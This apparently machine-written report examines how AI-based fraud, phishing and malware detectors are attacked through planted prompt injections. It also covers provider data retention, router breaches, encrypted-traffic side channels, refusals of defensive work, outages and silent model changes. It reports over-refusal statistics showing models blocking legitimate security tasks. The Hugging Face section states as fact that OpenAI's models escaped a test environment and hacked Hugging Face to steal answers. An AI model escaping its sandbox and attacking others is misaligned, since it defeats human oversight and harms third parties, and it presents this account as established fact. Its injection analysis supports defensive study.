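Some advertising platforms now use AI to check adverts for fraud. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advert. The hidden text included a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advert.

The page contained 24 separate injection attempts. Some were invisible because of their size, colour or position, some were encoded or split into fragments, and some repeated the instruction in several languages. The attackers had labelled the attempts in the code by layer and method, which suggests that they were working through a list of known tricks, possibly with an AI's help.

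Unit 42 showed that a real scam page contained text designed to get past an AI ad reviewer, but not that any reviewer approved the page. A section heading in its article overstates this finding by calling it the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass". A few paragraphs later, the article says the team knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker.

Not all planted text comes from criminals trying to avoid detection. The article reports that only 9.5% of the injections Unit 42 detected across the web tried to get past AI content moderation, the category that includes the scam advert. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan. Another injection, on a personal blog, tries to waste an AI's resources by ordering it to print "cabbage" five million times. Many of the injections (37.8%) were in plain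 visible text.

Unit 42 grades the severity of each attack by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little visibility into which techniques succeed. A hidden instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no AI would obey it. The grades are useful for deciding what to worry about, but they don't measure damage.

GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight were meant to stop the analysis altogether, but the reports by ESET and SentinelLABS don't confirm that they succeeded against any deployed product either.

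### Why laboratory and field results differ

Koide and colleagues' messages got past GPT-5 on about 40% of phishing pages when the prompt was minimal, but Sublime has not seen any hidden text succeed. The laboratory results probably exaggerate the danger somewhat, and the field reports probably miss some of it.

Researchers can write better messages than attackers have used so far, because they can read each answer, see why a message failed and improve it. Alexopoulos and colleagues' stock claims failed against AI code reviewers, but nearly always succeeded once revised. Attackers who imitated FRUITSHELL, by contrast, copied one comment unchanged for more than a year.

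An attacker who can't see the verdict can try many messages at once, as the seller of military glasses did. If each of 24 messages had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would work about 38% of the time. But the chances are not independent, because a model that notices one hidden instruction is likely to distrust the rest. Including many messages may well backfire, as large numbers of reassuring comments did with the strong models in Cloudflare's experiment.

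Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the detector's prompt and model. In Koide and colleagues' test, a more detailed prompt cut GPT-5's failure rate to about 10%, and companies that sell detectors have presumably put more work into their prompts than a researcher puts into a minimal one. But companies that scan millions of items have a strong reason to use cheap models, which are often easier to mislead. Skynet's failure against o3 is therefore weak evidence that it would fail against a product running a weaker model.

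Most laboratory tests also examine a model on its own, whereas a product usually combines it with other checks. If planted text made the model miss 35% of phishing emails, and the other checks caught 90% of those, only 3.5% would reach anyone. This assumes that the other checks fail independently of the model, which is optimistic. In the campaign that Scholten and Filar describe, the attackers sent their emails from compromised business accounts, started the link at a Google address and pasted in a stolen email thread. Each trick targets a different check, so an email that gets past the model is more likely than average to get past the others too.

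Extra checks also lose much of their value if the model can overrule them, as Microsoft's triage agent can by closing an alert.

Successful attacks are also harder to find, so field reports can understate how often attacks succeed. Suppose attackers send 1,000 emails with planted text, and the text gets 50 of them past a product. The product stops the other 950, which the company's analysts can then study. The 50 successes reach people's inboxes as ordinary mail. If recipients report one in ten of those, the company ends up with a collection of 955 emails, of which five got through. The success rate in that collection is about 0.5%, while the actual rate is 5%.

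Even that assumes the company recognises why the five emails got through. It might blame a new domain or a compromised sender and never look for hidden text. A vendor that does find the cause has a commercial reason to fix the problem quietly. Sublime's statement that it has not seen the tactic work is honest and useful, but the company would probably say the same if the tactic worked occasionally.

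The lack of confirmed cases is still a reason to think that, as of late 2026, planted text rarely decides whether an attack succeeds. The text stays in the email or file after the attack, where anyone investigating a stolen password or an infected computer can read it. If it were a common cause of successful attacks, investigators should have found it by now.

Estimating how rarely this happens is much harder, because Check Point, Talos, Sublime and Unit 42 all started from suspicious files, emails or pages that somebody had already collected. A better estimate would have to start from a large set of confirmed break-ins and trace them back to the messages and files that the detectors let through.

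## Where scanned data goes when the model is hosted

A hosted model has to receive a copy of each email it checks, so the email leaves the organisation whether or not it is an attack. A person who asks a chatbot for help can leave out names and account numbers, but a mail scanner forwards whatever arrives, most of which is ordinary private correspondence.

Some of this material is directly useful to a thief. A password-reset link works for anyone who opens it before it expires, so a thief with a copy could take over the account. Code scanners send out unpublished source code, sometimes including keys that a programmer left in it. Security logs can contain stolen credentials, and the attack log that Hugging Face analysed on its own machines in July contained some. An investigator who uploads everything found beside a data-stealing program such as macOS.Gaslight may also upload the victim's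 data.

### One reset link, from the mail gateway to the provider's logs

Suppose an employee forgets the password for the company's payroll service, which emails a reset link. The company's mail gateway sends every message to a detector that uses OpenAI's API. Each API request passes through a router, which forwards it to one of several model providers. Developers use routers to manage keys, reduce costs and switch models when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

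| Stage | Who can read the link | How long a copy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | The company's mail administrators, and the vendor if it runs the gateway | As long as the company or vendor chooses |
| Outside service that opens links, if the company uses one | The service's operator, or anyone if the results are public | Until someone deletes the result |
| Router | Whoever runs the router or has broken into it | Seconds, unless the operator logs requests |
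| Network between these machines | Nobody, but an observer can measure the encrypted data | As long as the observer keeps the measurements |
| Provider's entry point | The provider, and any contractor that decrypts traffic for it | Seconds, unless one of them logs requests |
| Provider's model servers | The provider's systems | Up to 24 hours for cached calculations |
| Provider's abuse-monitoring logs | Automated safety systems, and staff in some cases | Up to 30 days by default, with exceptions |

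Encryption protects an email while it travels between machines, but each machine that processes the email has to decrypt it first. The company that submits the email for scanning may not know about all of these machines. For example, OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service to decrypt requests to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe, so a third company handles the email before any model does.

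If the reset link expires after an hour, a log that keeps it for 30 days holds a working link for only the first of those 720 hours, and a thief would have to read the log within that hour to use it. Long retention matters much more for the rest of the email, which doesn't expire, and for a cloud key in a scanned log file, which works until someone revokes it.

### What providers keep and why

Retention means the provider stores a request or its answer after the model has replied. By default, OpenAI stores both in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI also stores uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. Its Responses interface stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off.

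Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider discards the content once it has processed the request. OpenAI has to approve each customer for ZDR. Even then, encrypted data computed from the prompt can stay on its machines for up to 24 hours, and OpenAI keeps images that its filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. It gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. The series is plainly an attack, even though each request might look like a harmless failure. Attackers can also spread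 espionage and extortion campaigns over many sessions and accounts.

Customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, hospitals and law firms found them hard to adopt. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which automated systems still look for patterns over time, but customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier.

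As of late 2026, the main arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Who stores requests and answers | Who examines signs of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Nobody, apart from flagged images | Automated systems, one request at a time |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Automated systems across requests, then the customer |
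| Claude Fable and Mythos models, default | Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Automated systems, then approved Anthropic staff |
| Claude Fable models, temporary ZDR for eligible customers | Nobody | Automated systems, as requests arrive |
| Claude Fable models, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses its own storage | Automated systems across requests, then the customer |

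The 30-day default still applies to Claude Fable 5.2, the newest generally available model listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Older Claude models keep their previous terms. Anthropic can withdraw its temporary ZDR arrangement, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible after giving a customer written notice.

Anthropic's argument that detecting some misuse requires stored data is convincing. A system that keeps no record of requests can't detect a pattern across hundreds of them. But Anthropic's own redesign three months later suggests that the provider often doesn't need to hold the data. The redesign depends on trusting the customer, who receives the alerts and decides what to do about them, so it works better against someone using a bank's stolen credentials than against a customer who misuses the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier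 Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far back the monitoring goes, so outsiders can't tell whether an attacker could avoid it by working slowly.

Retention also benefits defenders, because stored requests can help the provider notice a stolen key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen customer credentials. If a thief used a detector's key to plan attacks, the requests would appear to the provider to come from the detector's owner, and a change in their pattern might be the only clue.

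### Staff review and training

Providers may store data without anyone reading it. Anthropic allows human review of retained conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged the content. A small group of approved reviewers does this work, and a log they can't alter records each access. OpenAI gives its staff no access to ZDR customers' content except the flagged images.

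A security detector is more likely than most applications to trigger a review because its requests are full of phishing pages and malicious code, which misuse filters are designed to detect. If a phishing gang sends 500 nearly identical emails, the detector may submit 500 nearly identical prompts with suspicious content, which somewhat resembles best-of-N jailbreaking. Anthropic also exempts flagged content from its automatic deletion after 30 days. The terms therefore probably protect a detector's data less well than a translation service's. Neither company publishes a review rate for security customers, so this is unconfirmed.

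If a provider also trained a later model on scanned emails, the model might repeat parts of them to strangers, even after the provider deleted the original log. OpenAI says it has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Outsiders can do little to check either statement, but both companies would risk a great deal by breaking such a clear promise.

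Those promises cover business products. In consumer versions of ChatGPT, a setting controls whether OpenAI can use a person's chats to improve its models. An analyst who pastes a suspicious email into a personal account may therefore allow OpenAI to train on it, even though sending the same email through their employer's OpenAI-based detector would not.

### A court can override the deletion date

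The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would normally have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement and to most ChatGPT subscriptions, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

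A company that scanned its mail through OpenAI's ordinary API in June 2025 would have expected OpenAI to delete the content within 30 days, but for months OpenAI was not allowed to delete it. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, though Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the judge made exceptions. In October, OpenAI said it was still storing "limited historical" user data from April to September, which a small legal and security team could access. It didn't specify how much of this data came from the API.

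According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company lost an appeal and gave the newspaper's lawyers access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after a process to remove or mask personal information. OpenAI is a party to the case and calls the demand an invasion of privacy. These were ChatGPT conversations, so they aren't evidence that anyone outside OpenAI read emails that a detector sent through the API.

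The case shows that data can be kept longer than the normal 30 days. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms allow longer storage when the law requires it, and the customer usually has no part in the lawsuit behind the requirement. The order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. Anthropic's requirement for Fable 5 removed this protection for its ZDR customers who used the model. Moving the logs to the customer's cloud account restores some of the protection, because a court would then normally have to deal with the customer, who could object.

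### Break-ins at routers and providers

A router is an attractive target because it handles every request and stores the keys for several providers. LiteLLM, a popular router, had two security failures in the spring of 2026.

In the first, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes on March 24 before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code searched the user's machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. It did not affect customers who ran the official packaged version of the router, which uses fixed versions of its components. LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its code.

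The second failure was a flaw that let an attacker read the router's database. SecurityWeek reports that the first attacks came 36 hours after the flaw appeared in a public list of vulnerabilities in April. The security company Sysdig saw the attackers go directly to three tables, which held API keys, credentials for model providers and the router's configuration.

In both cases the attackers were after keys, and neither account describes a theft of prompts. But someone with a customer's API key may be able to retrieve files or responses the customer left stored with the provider. A company that uses ZDR and uploads no files would lose less from the same theft.

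The router's operator can also be the attacker. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router holds the full request and response as readable text, so a dishonest operator can search the traffic for credentials. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites research that found malicious routers in real use that could steal secrets or manipulate the commands models send to software tools. It also cites an experiment in which an intermediary rewrote a model's answer. For a detector, this tampering is more alarming than the copying of a reset link, because a router could change "phishing" to "not phishing" without the change being visible to the model or its provider.

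Attackers can also break into AI companies directly. In the intrusion at Hugging Face, they reached internal datasets and several service credentials. How much scanned mail such a break-in exposes depends on how long the provider keeps it. An intruder who reads logs kept for 30 days gets up to a month of mail at once, but if the provider stores nothing, the intruder has to stay in the system and copy requests as they arrive.

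### What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

A person who can't decrypt a message can still measure it. Encryption of the usual kind hides the content but preserves the length, apart from a small constant:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Many chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could therefore observe a series of packets whose sizes and timing depend on the words in the answer.

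In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this series reveals what the user asked about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They sent them all to 28 hosted models, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a combined measure of precision and recall (the area under the precision–recall curve).

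For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that a classifier could find 20% of conversations about money laundering with 100% precision, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic.

This figure is weaker than it looks. The projected precision depends on the recall, r, and the false positive rate, f:

precision = r ÷ (r + 10,000 × f)

Four of the 17 models have a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm among roughly 2,340 unrelated conversations, about a fifth of the 11,716. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a test of about that size. One false alarm would have cut the precision at 20% recall from 100% to about 4.5%. The experiment shows convincingly that encrypted traffic reveals the topic, but it doesn't establish that an observer could search a whole country's traffic without getting an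 unmanageable number of false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading the projection conservatively.

The researchers began telling providers about the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random padding to each piece of a streamed answer. Padding lowered the attack's score on GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9% in a test. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, though better classifiers could bring it back. Sending tokens in groups of five or more helped considerably for most models, but only a little for GPT-4o mini.

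Detectors are less exposed than chatbots because only the finished verdict matters, so there is no reason to stream it. Without streaming, an observer sees one size and one delay instead of a long series. Even these might reveal something. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which the total length of a model's output, estimated from the response time, revealed which class the model had chosen. If a detector writes three sentences about each phishing email and three words about each harmless one, an observer could guess many of its verdicts. Padding every answer to the same length would prevent this with almost no overhead. The assistants that analysts chat with during an investigation often do stream, so the original attack applies to them.

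### Private links on urlscan.io

Security tools leaked private data before they used LLMs. In February 2022, GitHub told some customers that it had exposed the names of their private projects. An automated process had been sending web page addresses to urlscan.io, the page-scanning service, where the results were public.

Positive Security's *urlscan.io's SOAR spot* (2022) reports that those public results included password-reset links, shared documents, invoices and requests to sign contracts. In many cases a company's own security software had taken the link from an employee's email and submitted it for a public scan. Some companies had chosen the wrong setting. Others were affected by a bug that made scans public unless the user specified otherwise. The bug was in an integration for XSOAR, a Palo Alto Networks product that connects security tools.

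The researchers then emailed 23 people whose addresses had appeared in such scans, and put a different test link in each message. Nine of the links turned up on urlscan.io, most of them almost immediately. In a second round, 12 of 24 did. The recipients had all leaked data before, so these results don't mean that half of all companies had the problem. At an affected company, an attacker could request a password reset in an employee's name, wait for the employee's security tool to publish the link, and take over the account.

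After the report, urlscan.io made the visibility setting more prominent, let teams limit how public their scans could be and began deleting sensitive results regularly. Tines, a company that sells security automation, warns in *Automated information and data leaks* that misuse of other public analysis services, including VirusTotal, can also expose company data.

Sending scanned material to a hosted LLM is safer than this in one important way, because strangers can't search the provider's logs. A public page is far more dangerous than a private log for a short-lived reset link. But an LLM receives more than the link a page scanner needed, because its usefulness comes from reading the whole message. The provider also has its own reason to keep and examine that text, as Anthropic's policy shows, whereas urlscan.io published links mostly because of customers' mistakes.

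The same kind of mistake is still possible because OpenAI lets an organisation switch ZDR off for individual projects. If someone sets up a detector in one of those projects, OpenAI will keep the company's mail in its logs for up to 30 days. The detector will work as before, so nobody has an obvious reason to check.

### How fetching a link reveals the scanner

Positive Security's researchers learned about the scans from public results, which a phisher doesn't need because the phisher runs the website that the link leads to. If every email contains a different link, the first visit to a link shows that that email arrived and that a person or program opened it. A visit from a data centre's network address two seconds after delivery probably comes from a scanner.

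The visit suggests to the attacker that the email address is active and that its owner's company scans links. It also gives the attacker the scanner's network address and browser details, which help with cloaking. If the detector uses a web tool run by the model's provider, the visit may come from that provider's network and give the attacker a clue about which company's model to test pretexts on.

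A detector that never opened links would reveal nothing, but it would also never examine the phishing page, and an email with a new link and polite wording may contain little else to judge. Opening every link can also disrupt legitimate mail, because visiting some links immediately triggers an action. In the payroll example, if the reset link works only once, the scanner may use it up before the employee clicks it.

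## How dependence on a model provider weakens a defence

A detector that uses hosted inference depends on its provider, which can change, refuse or end the service. Detection can be disrupted without any attacker. The provider's filters may reject a malicious file submitted for analysis, a government may order the provider to withdraw a model, the servers may fail, or an update may change the model's verdicts. Security teams have always relied on suppliers, but a hosted model stops working as soon as the provider's servers go down, while an antivirus program with last week's updates keeps working without its maker's servers.

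### Refusals of defensive work

Models sometimes refuse security work even when no attacker has planted text to provoke a refusal. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%.

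The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making its settings more secure), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis. The zero may leave out refusals of log-related requests, because the researchers sorted the prompts by keyword and put each in the first category it matched. Log analysis was last on the list, so a prompt about finding malware in a log counted as malware analysis.

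The models refused prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times as often as other prompts (30.5% against 11.2%). The two groups contained different requests, so riskier tasks may explain part of the difference. Prompts that claimed authorisation, for instance by mentioning the defending team, were also refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%). To control for the task, the researchers reworded these prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Models may have learned to refuse such prompts because people who attempt jailbreaks make the same claims.

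The study's highest rate, 50% for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, is weak evidence because the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

The refusal counts are also rough. Software searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, including "potentially malicious", which is also a natural phrase in a good malware report, so the figure for malware analysis may be too high. Three of the researchers read 200 answers, half of which the software had flagged as refusals, and found refusals in 35%. Their numbers imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals, and that about five of the 100 unflagged answers were. In the full set, the software passed seven times as many answers as it flagged, so it could have missed about as many refusals as it wrongly counted. The overall rate could therefore be about right, even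 if the rates for particular tasks are wrong, and the sample doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the published rates are upper bounds.

A detector's refusal rate could differ a lot from these figures, because the students mostly wanted help with a task, while a detector is used to get a verdict. A student can also rephrase a refused request, but a detector sends the same prompt every time. Its instructions often state that it does authorised security work. The study suggests that this may make refusals more likely, although it did not test such instructions.

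### The Hugging Face investigation

Guardrails on commercial models also blocked requests from Hugging Face when it investigated its July 2026 break-in. The requests contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control servers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines.

Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced and without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The attacker was therefore less restricted than the defender, who faced full guardrails.

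Hugging Face's account is good evidence that guardrails can obstruct an investigation, but the company does not name the providers or say how many requests were blocked. It also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because its business is built around open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Even so, the company wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

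Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, argues in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no frontier provider offers incident responders a verified way past the guardrails. This is slightly too strong, since OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for security work, although it added Hugging Face only after the attack.

### Why providers block defenders

Providers have a good reason for guardrails, because an attacker can send the same request as a defender. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could come from the code's owner or from someone preparing to break in. In another example, three frontier models refused a request with one preamble but granted the same request with another. An attacker can write whichever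 preamble works, so a request's stated purpose is weak evidence of its real purpose.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A simple calculation shows why a provider might do so. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of granting a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one, blocking is better when

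p × H > (1 − p) × R

If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a needless refusal, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 99.9% of the requests at that threshold are harmless.

This argument is stronger for a request to write an exploit than for a request for a verdict, because the word "malicious" gives an attacker little help beyond a way to test malware before using it. A filter can still block the verdict. When Cohen gave Claude a Shai-Hulud file, the analysis began correctly, but a guardrail replaced it. The loss R also varies. A refusal may delay a programmer by a minute and an incident responder by several hours during an attack, and the provider bears little of the loss in either case.

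After the Hugging Face intrusion, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. OpenAI had not yet identified the attacker, and the intrusion turned out to show what capable models can do with reduced guardrails, which is the danger that providers cite. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the administration itself made US companies limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release.

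### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Both models became unavailable three days after their release.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that a US official confirmed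 the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that several less capable models could do the same. The objection is strong if true, but it rests on tests by Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

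On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use.

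The suspension probably did little damage to detectors, because few companies could have built one around a three-day-old model, and those that had could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. But it shows how quickly customers can lose a model through no fault of their own, and an order against an established model would affect far more defences. Companies outside the United States are more exposed to such orders. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American customers could have kept both models while foreign ones lost them.

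Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, which blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. Malicious code is more likely than an ordinary invoice to trigger the classifier, so in a detector built on Fable 5, the model might check mostly harmless files while many of the dangerous ones go to Opus 4.8. A company that tested Fable 5 only on harmless files would not notice this.

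### Outages

Technical failures are far more common than government orders. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. Anthropic's 90-day figure had risen to 99.5% by early September, when OpenAI reported 99.94% for its APIs, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* gives an estimated 99.99% for the payment company Stripe.

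The table shows what these figures would mean for a detector that receives 100,000 items a day at a steady rate.

| Service and period | Availability | Hours lost in 90 days | Items without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 | 85,500 |
| Claude API, to early September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 | 45,000 |
| OpenAI APIs, to early September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 | 5,400 |

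These averages cover all of a provider's models, so they can hide a serious failure of one model. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) counted disruptions lasting one to 24 hours that affected software developers from January 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours, and Anthropic had 303, totalling 838 hours. Each total is more than 5% of the period, several times the downtime implied by the availability figures, probably mainly because Wu counts the full length of a disruption even when it affects only some models or requests. A detector that relies solely on an affected model could be down for the whole disruption.

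User complaints also suggest that outages became more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports six days in the first quarter of 2025 on which complaints about one of four AI services rose above ten times their usual level, and 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

Two providers can fail together if they depend on the same cloud company. Status reports gave no cause for 95% of the disruptions in Wu's registry, but they attributed 27% of the rest to a cloud supplier. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within hours of each other, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped for more than an hour. Many reports attributed the problems to a Microsoft data centre region that all three use, but Notebookcheck found no documentation of a shared cause.

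A hosted detector is more vulnerable to outages than many other programs because it calls an LLM for every item it checks. Wu found that on the day of an eight-hour LLM disruption, about a third fewer operators than usual released new automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, apparently because they write code with AI. Programs already running kept trading, since they don't call an LLM before each trade.

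An attacker can benefit from an outage without causing it. Providers report outages on public status pages, so a phishing gang could prepare its emails and send them when one is announced. Waiting takes almost no effort, and it can be worthwhile even if only a few of the targets have detectors that fail open.

### Changes behind the same model name

A change to a provider's model can be harder to notice than an outage. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that providers may modify a model for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without announcing it.

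In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints, each serving one model from one provider, for such changes for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for shifts that were large compared with the endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

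Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models. Publishing a model's parameters therefore doesn't guarantee stability when another company runs the model. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The researchers asked four companies about some of the changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

The method cannot distinguish a new model from new software or hardware. It also cannot show whether a host has secretly substituted a cheaper model or a compressed copy, so the number of substitutions among the 37 is unknown. Some of the shifts may not have affected any useful task.

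Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a label that OpenAI attached to responses to identify the server configuration behind them. Over two months in 2026, they collected 69,600 labels for six model names, keeping the prompt and settings the same. Customers treat model names that include a date as fixed versions, but each dated name in the study returned between 37 and 163 different labels.

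This is compatible with Chauvin and colleagues' finding of no changes at OpenAI, because two configurations can run the same model and give nearly identical answers. The labels also support OpenAI's statement that the general name gpt-4o refers to the August 2024 version, since 121 of the 137 labels for that name also appeared with that version. But a customer can't use the labels to check that the system it tested is the one it now uses. OpenAI now describes the label as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

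Some changes clearly affect a model's behaviour. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT so agreeable that OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the model's name stayed the same. A detector built on an unusually agreeable model might more readily accept a phishing page's assurances. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed down in June 2026 over hidden limits on the model, after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Changes can also happen against the provider's wishes. Altered instructions reached the version of Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

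### How a changed model upsets a tuned threshold

Many detectors use a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. Suppose a company uses a model to give each email a risk score and blocks every email that scores above about 76. Harmless emails average 30 points with a standard deviation of 15, phishing emails average 90 with a standard deviation of 10, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. At this threshold, the company blocks one harmless email in 1,000. The provider then updates the model, and every score moves by eight points.

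| Model | Harmless emails blocked, per 100,000 | Phishing emails missed |
|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 100 | 9% |
| Every score 8 points lower | 15 | 29% |
| Every score 8 points higher | 530 | 2% |

The updated model ranks emails by risk as well as the old one did, so a test that measured only the ranking would find no difference, but the threshold is now wrong. Staff would quickly notice if a rise in scores caused five times as many false alarms. The drop in scores is more dangerous because staff would see fewer false alarms and might think the detector had improved, while it missed three times as much phishing.

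When a detector asks a model for a plain yes or no, the prompt affects how readily the model reports an attack, much as an explicit threshold would. Developers usually refine that prompt on one model. In Koide and colleagues' main experiment, the detailed prompt made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but made Grok 4 Fast easier to mislead. If a provider replaced one model with another, a prompt that had helped protect the detector could therefore make it easier to mislead.

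The studies of changing endpoints did not measure detectors' error rates, so it isn't known how often a real update causes a shift as large as the one in this example.

### Rehearsing against a shared model

Anyone can buy access to most of the models that detectors use. A phishing gang could therefore test messages on one of these models until it found one that the model failed to flag, then send that message to every company whose detector runs on the same model.

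If 1,000 companies each have a detector that misses 2% of malicious messages, a message gets past 20 companies on average, whether or not they share a model. Sharing a model matters when the attacker can choose among messages. If the detectors fail independently, the best of 50 messages gets past about 30 companies. But if the detectors classify every message the same way, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 gets past all 1,000, and the attacker can learn which one before sending any email.

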